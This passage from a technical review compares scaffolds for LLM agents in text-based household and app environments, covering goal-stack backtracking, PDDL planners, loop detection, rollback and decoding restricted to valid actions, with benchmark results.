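3. If the goal is complete, the scaffold removes it (*pop*). If the goal doesn't serve the task, the scaffold discards it and returns to the goal below (*backtrack*). If a prerequisite is missing, the scaffold puts it on top (*push*). After any of these changes, the model checks the new top goal.
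4. If the check calls for no change, the ReAct agent issues one command. It sees the instruction, the transcript and the top goal, but not the rest of the stack.
5. The model checks the goal again after a failed command or an important change in the environment. After two failures in a row on the same goal, it also diagnoses the cause.

The diagnosis must name one of four causes, and each cause triggers a fixed operation:

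| Cause | Example in the egg task | Operation |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | The agent is at the microwave with empty hands | Push "take the egg" |
| Wrong decomposition | The agent is trying to heat the egg in the sink | Backtrack to the goal below |
| Temporary failure | The agent misspelled the command | Try again |
| Unrecoverable | The agent is trying to take an egg that doesn't exist | Mark this path as failed and backtrack |

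Retrying a failed command is less useful in ALFWorld than in software, where a server may fail once and then work. ALFWorld is deterministic, so the same command will fail again unless something else has changed.

Several limits keep the loop from running forever. The stack can hold at most six goals, and each goal can receive at most four prerequisites, except the instruction itself, which can receive only one. The scaffold also rejects vague proposals such as "search everywhere" and prerequisites that the model has already suggested for the same goal.

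Backtracking changes the agent's plan but doesn't undo the actions it has already taken. If the agent has put a cold egg on the table, the egg stays there, and the agent has to plan from that point.

### Running the loop on the egg task

If the model answers every check correctly, the algorithm handles the egg like this:

| Goals on the stack, top goal last | Result of the check | What happens |
|---|---|---|
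| Egg task | The egg is cold | Push "heat the egg" |
| Egg task, heat the egg | The agent isn't holding it | Push "take the egg" |
| Egg task, heat the egg, take the egg | The agent isn't at the countertop | Push "go to the countertop" |
| Egg task, heat the egg, take the egg, go to the countertop | Ready | The agent goes there; pop |
| Egg task, heat the egg, take the egg | Ready | The agent takes the egg; pop |
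| Egg task, heat the egg | The agent isn't at the microwave | Push "go to the microwave" |
| Egg task, heat the egg, go to the microwave | Ready | The agent goes there; pop |
| Egg task, heat the egg | Ready | The agent heats the egg; pop |
| Egg task | The agent isn't at the table, but the instruction has used up its one prerequisite | The agent goes to the table and puts the egg there |

The agent needs the minimum of six commands, but the model also performs at least nine checks.

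Suppose the first check misses the problem and the agent puts the cold egg on the table. This changes the environment, so the model checks the instruction again. If this check detects that the egg was never heated, the scaffold pushes "heat the egg" onto the stack and the agent finishes in nine commands. If the check wrongly marks the task as complete, the scaffold removes the last goal from the stack and the attempt ends with the egg still cold. The same language model acts and checks, so an error in interpreting the instruction can easily affect both.

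### How much the loop helps

Liu and colleagues compared their method with ReAct and with ReflAct, which prompts the agent to relate its current state to the goal. They tested them on ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
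| Qwen3.5-9B | ReAct | 81.34 | 33.18 | 17.26 | 8.63 |
| | ReflAct | 86.57 | 36.97 | 22.62 | 13.19 |
| | Verify-Backtrack | 87.31 | 47.39 | 35.71 | 30.70 |
| GPT-4o | ReAct | 85.07 | 50.71 | 48.81 | 30.22 |
| | ReflAct | 93.28 | 51.66 | 47.62 | 28.54 |
| | Verify-Backtrack | 94.78 | 57.35 | 50.00 | 31.65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | ReAct | 84.33 | 57.82 | 60.12 | 56.12 |
| | ReflAct | 86.57 | 66.35 | 61.31 | 48.68 |
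| | Verify-Backtrack | 94.78 | 71.56 | 66.07 | 59.95 |

The loop has the highest score in every column for every model, but its lead over ReflAct in ALFWorld is sometimes small. With Qwen3.5-9B, the loop solved 117 of the 134 household tasks and ReflAct solved 116. With GPT-4o, the difference was two tasks. The loop had a clear lead only with DeepSeek-V3.2, where it solved 11 more tasks. Qwen3.5-9B, the small model, gained more in ScienceWorld, where it solved 100 of 211 tasks with the loop and 78 with ReflAct.

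Qwen3.5-9B improved most in AppWorld, where many actions require the agent to log in first. In one task, which involved settling a dinner bill through a payment app, the ReAct agent called the app without logging in and received an error. It then alternated between more unauthorized calls and badly formed login attempts until it ran out of steps. With the loop, the first error triggered a check, the model identified the missing login, and the scaffold pushed it onto the stack. The agent logged in and completed the task. An authorization error is a much better clue than ALFWorld's "Nothing happens.", which may be one reason the loop helps this model less in ALFWorld.

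The results by task type also raise doubts about whether step order is what makes household tasks hard. Heating and cooling tasks have the same dependencies, except that cooling uses a fridge instead of a microwave. Yet Qwen3.5-9B with ReAct solved 95.2% of the cooling tasks and only 52.2% of the heating tasks. An agent that can put the steps in order for cooling should be able to do so for heating, so something else must be causing many of the heating failures. The loop raised the heating score to 65.2%, or three more tasks out of 23, and left the cooling score unchanged.

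Liu and colleagues then removed either the checks or the diagnosis and kept the stack:

| ALFWorld success | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no stack | 81.34% | 85.07% | 84.33% |
| Full loop | 87.31% | 94.78% | 94.78% |
| Without checks | 76.12% | 93.28% | 87.31% |
| Without diagnosis | 79.85% | 82.84% | 81.34% |

Without the diagnosis, all three models did worse than with plain ReAct. A goal stack can evidently hurt performance if the agent has no good way to abandon a bad goal, because the scaffold keeps directing it back to that goal. Removing the diagnosis also removes the retry limit, so the drop doesn't show how much the four causes contribute on their own.

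The number of extra tokens the loop uses depends on the environment. For Qwen3.5-9B, the average ALFWorld attempt used 67,100 tokens with the loop and 63,100 with ReAct, and the number of tokens per solved task was almost the same. In ScienceWorld, the loop used 2.4 times as many tokens per attempt and 71% more per solved task. On the hard AppWorld tasks, it used twice as many tokens per attempt but solved so many more tasks that it used 44% fewer tokens per solved task.

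### When naming the precondition isn't enough

*Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* tested a similar idea in a visual household simulator. When a step failed, the model received a separate prompt to check whether an earlier step was missing. Removing this prompt lowered GPT-4o's success rate from 36.46% to 32.04%.

However, the model found a missing precondition in 93% of the failed steps that reached this prompt, and only 14% of those steps then succeeded. The researchers examined 30 steps that still failed after the agent had carried out the suggested fix:

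- In 16 cases, the agent couldn't find the object it needed.
- In 10 cases, the model had named the right precondition, but the action failed anyway, possibly because the agent was standing at the wrong angle or something was in the way.
- In 4 cases, the model had named the wrong precondition.

Missing objects accounted for 41.1% of all failed steps and bad positioning for 32.2%. The classic precondition errors were much rarer: picking something up with a full hand (4.7%), putting something down with an empty hand (3.4%) and slicing without a knife (2.1%). In ALFWorld's text game, "go to" always puts the agent in the right spot, so positioning isn't a problem, but the agent still has to find the object. A scaffold that treats every failure as a missing precondition will often make the agent try to fix the wrong problem.

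### Agents that know the rules and still break them

If agents violated preconditions only because they didn't know them, an agent that had read them all would rarely violate any. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu et al.) checked this in October 2026 with 1,800 attempts at planning tasks.

Each task was written in the *Planning Domain Definition Language* (PDDL), a notation that lists the preconditions and effects of every action. A program can use these descriptions to check whether an action is possible and whether a plan reaches the goal. The agents never saw the PDDL, but they could read the same rules in ordinary English.

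The 50 tasks cover stacking blocks, moving balls with a two-handed robot, delivering packages, distributing work among servers and assigning hospital beds. In one task, an agent has to move all the work to one server and switch off the other. It may switch off a server only after moving all the work off it.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested each model both on writing a complete plan in advance and on acting step by step with tools for reading the rules and the current state. An impossible action ended the attempt. The table shows success on the 40 solvable tasks.

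| Model | Complete plan, plain prompt | Complete plan, best prompt | Step by step, ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.5% | 77.5% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.5% | 27.5% | 7.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 45.0% | 65.0% | 32.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 25.0% | 25.0% | 12.5% |

Every model did worse when it acted step by step than when it wrote a complete plan. Violated preconditions ended about two thirds of the step-by-step attempts on solvable tasks and appeared in roughly half of the complete plans. Two additions to ReAct, a memory for lessons from rejected calls and a critic that reviewed each action, didn't raise any model's success rate. The critic was the same model reading the same transcript, so it had no new facts to correct the agent with.

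The agents queried the current state before only 7.3% of their actions, although the prompt advised them to do so when unsure. This can't fully explain the drop, because a model that writes its plan in advance never queries the state. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues think a more likely cause is that the agents committed to single actions before they had a complete plan.

### Why acting need not be worse than planning

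The lower scores could simply mean that acting step by step is harder. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that it isn't in their test, by showing how to turn any planner into an agent that does at least as well:

1. The agent makes $c$ calls to read the goal, the objects, the rules and the starting state. In this test, $c = 4$.
2. It now has all the information that the planner gets, so it runs the planner internally and obtains a plan $\pi$.
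3. It carries out the actions in $\pi$ one at a time and then declares the task finished.

The agent starts in the same state as the planner assumed, and each action always has the same effect. If the plan is valid, every action works and the agent reaches the goal. It needs $c + |\pi| + 1$ calls, where $|\pi|$ is the number of actions in the plan, so the argument requires

$$c + |\pi| + 1 \le K,$$

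where $K$ is the call limit. For a solvable task whose shortest plan has $L^*$ actions, the limit is the larger of 20 and $3L^*$. The server task takes four actions, so the agent needs nine calls and may use 20. All the successful plans in the study fit within the limit.

The proof shows that a better agent was possible with the same model, but not that a ReAct prompt will produce one. It also depends on the agent being able to learn everything at the start. An ALFWorld agent can't do this, because it doesn't know which drawer holds the egg. Once it has found the egg, though, the rest of the task is predictable enough that it could write down all the remaining steps and revise them only if an observation contradicts the plan.

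These results may not carry over to current agents in household tasks. All four models are old and don't reason at length before answering. None of the tasks takes place in a home, and Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran each combination of model and method only once per task. Treating every impossible action as fatal also makes step-by-step agents look worse than they would in ALFWorld, where the same mistake wastes only one command. Song and Hoehndorf (2026) report in *MemPlan* that GPT-5.1 with ReAct solved 98.5% of the ALFWorld tasks in an average of 10.92 steps. It couldn't have done so if it had often violated preconditions and failed to recover.

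### Recognizing an impossible task

Ten of the 50 planning tasks have no solution. In one, the destination city has no truck to deliver the package. In another, neither of the robot's hands can pick up a ball. The prompts explained how to declare a task unsolvable, but the models did so in only 32 of 360 attempts (8.9%). When the models wrote complete plans, more than half of their correct answers were for the robot task. When they acted step by step, they usually continued until they attempted an impossible action.

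In 1,440 attempts at solvable tasks, the models made the opposite mistake only once, wrongly declaring a task unsolvable. A builder could therefore encourage these models to give up more readily without much risk at first, although nobody knows how quickly false alarms would rise. Longer reasoning may help, but in an older test that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognized only 27% of unsolvable block-stacking tasks.

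The Verify-Backtrack Loop doesn't solve this problem. When the model diagnoses a failure as unrecoverable, the scaffold only returns to the next goal down the stack. At the bottom of the stack, it keeps the instruction and starts again, so an agent with an impossible task continues until it reaches a limit.

A household agent can recognize some impossible tasks immediately, such as heating an egg in a kitchen with no microwave. But it can conclude that there is no egg only after searching every place that could hold one. The scaffold should therefore accept the answer "impossible" only when the agent gives a reason that a program can check, such as a missing appliance or a complete list of the places it searched.

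### Leaving the order to a planning program

A program can put the steps in order if someone has written down the preconditions. In Song and Hoehndorf's method, MemPlan, a small language model translates each observation into facts, and a conventional planning program finds a sequence of actions that leads to the goal. To heat the egg, the agent must be holding it at the microwave, and to get it the agent must go to the countertop, so the planner puts the trip to the countertop first. The agent carries out the first action, updates the facts and plans again.

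The planner needs a complete description of the world, but the agent may not have found the egg yet. MemPlan therefore adds a placeholder for the egg and a list of places where it might be. Checking a place carries a lower penalty if the place seems more relevant to the task, so the planner tends to choose those places. If the agent searches a place and doesn't find the egg, the program removes that place from the list.

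| Method | ALFWorld success | Average steps | Tokens for all 134 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with ReAct | 83% | 38.18 | 5.07 million |
| GPT-5.1 with ReAct | 98.5% | 10.92 | 2.74 million |
| MemPlan | 100% | 6.91 | 0.91 million |

MemPlan and GPT-5.1 had similar success rates, but MemPlan used a third of the tokens. Its step count is surprisingly low. Given the mix of task types, even an agent that knew where everything was would need about 5.6 commands per task on average. That leaves MemPlan only 1.3 commands per task for searching and opening doors, which is very little in a game where objects are hidden.

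Song and Hoehndorf also put the written rules into GPT-4o's prompt without a planner, and its success rate rose from 21% to 86%. Some of that gain may come from telling the model which actions exist, but the result suggests that a builder who has the rules should at least include them in the prompt.

ALFWorld comes with such rules, but a real home doesn't. If the rules are wrong or incomplete, the planner will produce plans that don't work. MemPlan can also permanently rule out the right cupboard if the language model misreads an observation.

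### Cooking, where steps have to overlap

In ALFWorld, heating an egg takes one command and the egg is hot immediately. Real cooking takes time, and a good cook does something else while waiting. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Robotouille*, built a cooking simulator to test this. When an agent starts to cook a patty at step $i$, the simulator starts a timer

$$h(x) = d - (x - i),$$

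where $d$ is the cooking time and $x$ the current step. The patty is cooked when the timer reaches zero.

Suppose a patty takes one command to start and five more steps to cook, and cutting the lettuce takes four commands. An agent that starts the patty first can cut the lettuce while it cooks and finish both in six steps. An agent that cuts the lettuce first needs ten. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues stop an attempt at 1.5 times the shortest possible length, which would be nine steps here. The second agent would fail even though all its commands were valid and it met every precondition.

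GPT-4o with ReAct completed 47% of the recipes without delays but only 11% of those with delays. The recipes with delays were also more complicated, so the researchers tested three of them again with instant cooking. Success on these three averaged 53% without delays and 30% with them. The waiting itself therefore makes the tasks harder, although each average comes from only 30 attempts. Agents that started the slow steps first succeeded in 16% of attempts, compared with 6% for those that didn't.

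Over half of the failures in recipes with delays came from breaking a rule of the kitchen and had little to do with timing. The rule was usually that a stove or cutting board must hold exactly one item before the agent can use it. One agent needed a stove for chicken, but the stove had bread on it. The agent repeatedly picked up the bread to clear the stove, then put it back to free its hands. Each action met one precondition and undid the other, whereas putting the bread somewhere else would have met both.

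Explaining the rules in more detail cut these failures on three recipes from eight to four. But success rose only from 30% to 40%, a difference that could be due to chance, because other errors became more common. The agents more often assumed that meat on a stove was already cooked. In another run, on a recipe without delays, an agent's 16-step plan for a burger and a sandwich left out cutting the onion, lettuce and tomato.

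A goal stack handles overlapping steps poorly. If "boil the water" is on top, the agent can't start on the bread goal below it until the water has boiled. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* makes the same objection to methods that split a task into a tree of subgoals. Its method, GiG, keeps a graph of the situations the agent has been in and lets the agent start a new subgoal whenever one becomes possible. GiG also uses the simulator's rules to show the model what each valid action would do.

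| Model | Method | Without delays | With delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | ReAct | 63.6% | 24.7% |
| Small Qwen model and planner | MemPlan | 71.2% | 41.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | ReAct | 74% | 31% |
| Qwen3-235B | GiG | 93% | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | ReAct | 53% | 16% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GiG | 91% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | ReAct | 92% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | GiG | 92% | 66% |

The first two rows come from Song and Hoehndorf and the others from the GiG study, which allowed three times the shortest possible number of steps. *ReCAP* (2025) allowed four times the shortest number. An agent that stands and waits can still finish within a generous limit, so comparing scores from different studies doesn't show which model is better at overlapping its work. Within each study, delays lowered every score, including the planning program's.

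A well-timed schedule still fails if the robot can't carry out the first step. *Robust Asynchronous Planning via Auto-Formalization* (2026) tested several ways of scheduling ten of these recipes with four language models. Most of the schedules failed at the first or second step because the robot was in the wrong place or its hand wasn't in the right state. The only method that completed any recipes translated the task into a version of PDDL that can represent how long an action takes. Its average success rate was 17.5%.

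## Choosing commands the environment accepts and getting out of loops

A good plan works only if the agent can write each step as a command that the game accepts. Thinking first doesn't guarantee this, since the older models that Bhambri and colleagues checked often wrote an invalid command right after a thought. A developer can tell the agent more about the commands and step in when it keeps repeating one that fails.

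### Four ways to get a valid command

| Method | What the agent no longer has to work out | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | Nothing | Unknown verbs, wrong names, unmet preconditions |
| Command templates in the prompt | The verbs and the word order | Wrong object, wrong place, full hand |
| List of admissible actions in the prompt | The exact wording and the preconditions of the next command | The agent ignores the list or picks a useless command |
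| Decoding restricted to valid actions | The same, and it cannot write anything else | Useless commands, or a false record of the state |

*TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that write their commands as free text. The prompt asks for a single short phrase such as "get lamp" and suggests typing "help" when stuck, but gives no worked examples or rules. With up to 100 steps per game, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 75.0% on 12 ALFWorld games, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reasons before it answers, scored 83.3%, a difference of one game. So even models from early 2025 could usually find the right wording by themselves.

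Templates remove most of the guessing, but they have to match the installed version of the game. The 2022 exemplars use "put" for setting an object down, while a prompt in *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) uses "move", followed by the object and the place. An agent that copies the wrong verb could get every earlier step right and still fail at the last command.

A list of admissible actions gives the agent much more information. When the agent reaches the microwave with an egg in its hand, "heat egg 1 with microwave 1" appears in the list, so the agent can see that it has met the preconditions. If its hand is full, the list contains no "take" commands. An agent with the list therefore has an easier task than the original ReAct agent, and comparing their success rates can be misleading.

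Many recent studies give the agent a list of the commands it can currently use. In *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026), the prompt at every step contains the task, the latest few observations and actions, and this list. *Act More, Decide Less* also provides command templates, because its agent may write up to six commands in one turn and the list covers only the state before the first. If any command is invalid, the scaffold rejects the whole turn, including the valid commands before it.

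Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, measured how much the list of accepted commands matters by running Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in ALFWorld with the list and then with only a description of the command format. They also trained the model to predict the next observation. In one version of this training, a coin flip decided the reward, so the reward contained no information about the game.

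| | Untrained, with list | Untrained, no list | Coin-flip training, with list | Coin-flip training, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 11.5% | 0.02% | 30.4% | 14.3% |
| Steps without an executed command | 63.3% | 98.4% | 19.5% | 55.7% |
| Steps spent repeating a cycle | 24.7% | 66.3% | 1.9% | 4.7% |

Without a list of valid commands in its prompt, the untrained model almost never got a command to work. Even with the list, nearly two thirds of its steps failed. Any command copied from the list would have worked, so in the failed steps the model, which was free to ignore the list, must have written something else or broken the required format.

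The effect of the coin-flip training is surprising. Che and colleagues found that all their trained models compared alternatives and revised their choices more often before acting, which may be why they looped less. Training on correct observations made the model better at predicting what a command would do, but this evidently did not ensure that it could write one, since without the list it solved only 9.0% of the tasks, fewer than after the coin-flip training.

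Admissible actions can also be useless. In a run from *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection*, the agent had to put a soap bottle in the toilet but put a spray bottle there instead. The game accepted every command, and a list of admissible actions would have included them all.

### What "Nothing happens." leaves out

When a command fails, the agent needs to know why. Most text games at least distinguish a command they don't recognize from one that is currently impossible. Cui and colleagues point out that ALFWorld is the only one of their five environments that doesn't make this distinction. In the original design, the camera images made up for this, but a text-only agent has no other source of information.

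| Why the command failed | Example | How the agent could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Full hand | Taking a cloth while holding a towel | Type "inventory" |
| Wrong place | Cleaning a knife while standing at a countertop | Go to the sink and try again |
| Wrong verb | Typing "wash" where the game has "clean" | Check the list or templates, or type "help" |

Each cause needs a different response, and the wrong response produces the same message again. An agent that treats the problem as a wrong verb can try a dozen synonyms when the actual problem is that it is already holding something. *Reflexion* (2023), a study of agents that learn from failed attempts, reports that agents in ALFWorld commonly make a related mistake, acting as if they are holding an object they don't have.

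A more specific message helps only if it is correct. In ScienceWorld, an agent in the bedroom typed "pick up battery" when the battery was in the workshop, and got the reply "No known action matches that input." The agent concluded that its wording was wrong, but the same command worked once it was back in the workshop. A message that suggests the wrong cause, as this one did, may be worse than one that gives no cause.

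The scaffold can add feedback that the game leaves out. In *PEARL* (2026), an agent that writes a command outside the admissible list, or fails to mark its command, gets a separate message instead of the usual prompt, which tells it that the command itself was the problem. *LLF-Bench* (2023) gives the agent much more help, through written feedback that a program generates partly from an optimal solution to the task. This feedback can reveal what to do next as well as what went wrong, so a success rate obtained with it is hard to compare with others.

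A scaffold can also help the agent interpret the replies it already has. *ACCORD* (2026) adds a second agent that infers the state of the room from earlier commands and whether they worked. Of 109 household tasks, GPT-5-mini solved 85 with this help and 77 with ReAct alone. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 88 to 96. Having GPT-5-mini critique and revise its own work, without this summary, lowered its average to 68. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vague error messages, but it suggests that the agents weren't using all the information they had.

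### One hand towel and a hundred steps

The agent that took a hand towel when it needed a clean cloth shows how far one early action can reach. It picked up the towel with its second command, and then almost everything it tried failed:

| Command | Reply | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the hand towel at the sink | "Nothing happens." | The game doesn't let players wash hand towels |
| Take the soap bar from the sink | "Nothing happens." | The hand is full |
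| Take cloth 3 from the countertop | "Nothing happens." | The hand is full |

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* attributes the whole failure to the agent's full hand. But a full hand can't explain why the first command failed, since an agent has to hold an object to clean it. The sink wasn't broken either, because agents in the same experiment used sinks successfully 80 times. More likely, the same two words had two different causes within a few steps, which made the situation even harder to understand.

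At the countertop, the agent could have solved the problem with two commands: put down the towel and take the cloth. Instead, it asked to roll the game back to an earlier state. The same language model, acting as a reviewer, decided that the sink couldn't clean things and that the soap bar might be impossible to pick up. Later reviews concluded that the cloth couldn't be picked up. These conclusions went into a memory that rollbacks didn't erase.

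The scaffold rolled the game back nine times. Six of those rollbacks returned to a point where the agent was already holding the towel, in one case because the scaffold counted the towel as progress worth keeping. The fourth rollback returned to the beginning, when the agent was holding nothing, but the agent walked to the towel holder and took the towel again. By the time it reached its limit of 100 steps, it had tried to clean the towel eight times and to take the cloth five times.

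The reviewer already had instructions to check the agent's position and state before blaming anything else, but it applied them badly. A program that compares what the agent is holding with the attempted command would be more reliable here than another instruction in a prompt.

The memory entries also left out a crucial condition, that the agent couldn't take the cloth while holding a towel. They recorded that the cloth couldn't be taken, which was false and steered the agent away from the one object it needed. Including the condition would have made the entries true and useful in every later attempt.

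### How often loops cause failure

Bai, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *SkillDAG*, counted the causes of failure for a recent model. Their method gives the agent a library of 37 written procedures for household tasks, such as how to cool an object. The procedures form a graph that shows which ones depend on or conflict with others, and the agent can search it while it works. MiniMax-M2.7 solved 94 of the 140 ALFWorld tasks set in familiar rooms, with a limit of 30 steps. The other 46 failed as follows:

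| Type of failure | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Loop of rejected commands | 32 | The agent kept getting "Nothing happens." |
| Budget used up | 8 | The agent searched sensibly but ran out of steps |
| Stopped early | 6 | The agent ended in a wrong final state |

Loops account for 70% of the failures. Most often, the agent tried to use an object at another location without going there first. It usually responded by searching the library again, which gave it more advice when it needed to move. In five of the six runs that stopped early, the agent put the object in place without heating, cooling or cleaning it.

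The success rates by task type don't follow the length of the task:

| Task type | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Examine in Light | 13 of 13 | 100% |
| Clean & Place | 21 of 27 | 78% |
| Heat & Place | 11 of 16 | 69% |
| Cool & Place | 17 of 25 | 68% |
| Pick & Place | 20 of 35 | 57% |
| Pick Two & Place | 12 of 24 | 50% |

The agent did worse at moving one object without changing it, the simplest chore on this list, than at cleaning, heating or cooling. If the only difference between chores were that extra steps added chances to fail, it would have done better on the simplest one. Bai and colleagues don't break down the loops by task type, so the reason remains unclear.

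A stronger model eliminated most of these failures. With the same library and 30 steps, gpt-5.2-codex reached 93.6%, which leaves nine failures. Even when the prompt contained all the procedures, it reached 89.3%, compared with 47.1% for MiniMax-M2.7. Loops are therefore mainly a concern for builders who use a smaller or cheaper model.

### Breaking a loop without starting over

Getting out of a loop starts with detecting it. *Reflexion* interrupted the agent when it had repeated the same action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or when it had taken more than 30 actions. The agent then wrote down what had gone wrong and restarted the task, but a scaffold can use the same trigger to intervene in the current attempt.

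The rule would have missed much of the trouble with the hand towel, because that agent kept changing its commands without fixing the problem, trying to take a soap bar, a cloth and a spray bottle. Counting consecutive replies of "Nothing happens.", whatever the command, would catch this sooner. It also wouldn't flag a normal search, because opening ten drawers produces ten different replies.

Once the scaffold has detected a loop, it can go through the likely causes in order of cost:

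1. **Check the hand.** If the agent is trying to take something while holding something else, it has to put that down first. The "inventory" command costs one step, or none if a program already keeps track.
2. **Check the place.** If the object or appliance isn't at the agent's location, the scaffold accepts only a "go to" command next.
3. **Check the wording.** If the hand and the place are fine, the scaffold shows the agent the templates or the admissible actions.
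4. **Change the subgoal.** If the command still isn't available, the agent should try another object or another approach.

The order of the checks matters because a fix that works for one loop can do nothing for another. Forcing the agent to move elsewhere would probably have helped in many of MiniMax-M2.7's loops, but the agent with the towel would have carried it to the next corner of the room and failed there too. The goal stack in the Verify-Backtrack Loop can make similar corrections, but it relies on the model to name the missing condition, while these checks need only the commands and replies. None of the studies here tests the four checks as a sequence, so a builder should measure whether they help before relying on them.

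### Returning to a saved state

If an agent has gone badly wrong, the scaffold can restore an earlier state of the game and let the agent continue from there. The method in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* works like this:

1. Before every action, the scaffold saves the state of the game and the transcript.
2. After several steps, or whenever the agent asks for a rollback, a reviewer decides whether the current path is still worth following. The agent can't order a rollback itself.
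3. If the answer is no, the model first picks out the stretch of the transcript where things went wrong, and then a saved state within it.
4. The model writes down what the abandoned steps revealed about the environment and why they failed.
5. The scaffold restores the saved state and removes the later steps from the transcript, but keeps the notes.

The reviewer also sets the time until the next review. It gives the situation an urgency $\rho$ between 0 and 1, and the next review takes place after

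$$L = L_{\min} + (1-\rho)(L_{\max} - L_{\min})$$

steps. With the standard settings of 4 and 8, an urgent case gets another review after four steps and a calm one after eight.

For the third step, let $l$ and $u$ be the first and last saved states in the suspicious stretch. The ideal choice is

$$r^* = \max\{\, i \in [l,u] : \text{state } i \text{ avoids the cause of the failure} \,\}.$$

This is the latest state that doesn't already contain the problem, so the agent keeps as much of its work as possible. For the agent with the towel, it would be the state just before it took the towel. In practice, a language model has to estimate which states avoid the cause, and it can't do that if it has misidentified it.

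In the run with the soap bottle, the agent put the spray bottle in the toilet, then noticed its mistake and requested a rollback. The scaffold returned it to the moment before it opened the third cabinet, with notes on what all three cabinets contained. The agent opened that cabinet again, went to a countertop it hadn't visited, found the soap bottle and finished the task.

The table compares the method with ReAct, with Reflexion and with GA-Rollback, an earlier rollback method, all in ALFWorld with at most 50 steps.

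| Model | ReAct | Reflexion | GA-Rollback | Rollback with notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 67.2% | 74.6% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.8% | 77.6% | 62.7% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 96.3% | 97.0% | 89.6% | 99.3% |

Rollback doesn't always improve results. GA-Rollback helped the weakest model but lowered DeepSeek-V3's score by 23 points. The newer method did best with all three models, although the strongest, Qwen3.8-27B, rarely rolled back. It averaged 0.036 rollbacks per task, or about five across all 134 tasks, and solved four more tasks than with ReAct. Some of the gain may also come from the reviews, which add notes to the agent's memory even when no rollback follows.

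The separate effects of restoring states and giving the agent notes are known only for ScienceWorld, where DeepSeek-V3 solved 67.9% of the tasks with ReAct, 69.4% with restored states alone, 70.5% with notes alone and 76.8% with both. An agent that returns to an earlier state has no reason to choose differently without notes, but notes alone don't undo the consequences of its actions.

In *Travel Back to Move Forward*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a command for rewinding the environment and let them decide when to use it. The command made almost no difference to a small model, Qwen3-4B, in ALFWorld. Its success rate with ReAct went from 40.0% to 41.0%, and without exemplars it fell from 35.0% to 34.2%. After the researchers trained the model to rewind and to learn from abandoned paths, it solved 92.7% of the tasks without rewinding and 94.0% with it. Nearly all of the improvement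 therefore came from training rather than from rewinding during the test.

The same trained approach gained much more from rewinding in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse. Success rose from 76.6% to 87.5%. A box pushed into a corner is stuck, so the player can recover only by going back. Cui and colleagues note that ALFWorld has no such dead ends. The agent with the spray bottle could have left it in the toilet and continued looking for the soap bottle, since the task didn't require the toilet to be otherwise empty. In ALFWorld, a rollback mostly clears a misleading transcript and undoes a few wasted moves, but it doesn't restore the steps the agent has already used.

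All of this depends on an environment that can be reset. Where ALFWorld has no saved copy of a state, the scaffold restarts the game and repeats the commands up to the chosen point, which works because the same commands always lead to the same state. Nobody can restart a real kitchen, and even on a computer, restoring local files doesn't recall a sent email. Ye and colleagues warn against assuming that restoring a simulation reverses real consequences. A household robot would have to undo its mistakes with ordinary actions, such as hanging the towel back up, and some mistakes would be permanent.

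### Making invalid commands impossible

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that prevents invalid commands instead of recovering from them. The agent is neurosymbolic, meaning it combines a neural network, here a language model that can also read images, with explicit logical rules. It plays the visual version of ALFWorld, so it has to recognize objects in camera images, and it never sees a list of admissible actions.

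The agent first explores. The model decides where to look and what to open, while a program records what the agent finds. The program accepts an object's location only if several viewpoints or a successful interaction confirm it. When the agent has found everything the task needs, it stops exploring and plans the remaining steps from this record.

For planning, the program uses household rules written in the planning notation PDDL. If $s$ is the set of facts that are true now and $\text{pre}(a)$ the preconditions of action $a$, the valid actions are

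$$\mathcal{A}(s) = \{\, a : \text{pre}(a) \subseteq s \,\}.$$

A language model writes an action one token at a time. Suppose it has written the partial command $u$ and gives the next token $v$ the probability $p(v \mid u)$. The program changes this to

$$p'(v \mid s, u) \propto p(v \mid u)\cdot \mathbb{1}\big[\,uv \text{ begins some action in } \mathcal{A}(s)\,\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the agent is holding a towel, for example, any token that could only lead to "take cloth 3" gets a probability of zero. After each complete action, the program updates the facts and works out the valid actions again. The first action is valid in the starting state, the second in the state that results from it, and so on, so the whole plan must be valid.

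This guarantee holds only if the rules describe the environment correctly and the agent has identified the right objects in the right places. Even then, it means only that the agent can carry out the plan, not that the plan will achieve anything. A program therefore explores many possible continuations and prefers those that seem to bring the agent closer to the goal.

Albinhassan and colleagues tested both parts separately with Qwen3.5-27B, using the same record of the room each time:

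| Planning method | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| The model writes the plan freely | 15.4% |
| Only valid actions | 32.3% |
| Only search | 29.2% |
| Valid actions and search | 95.5% |

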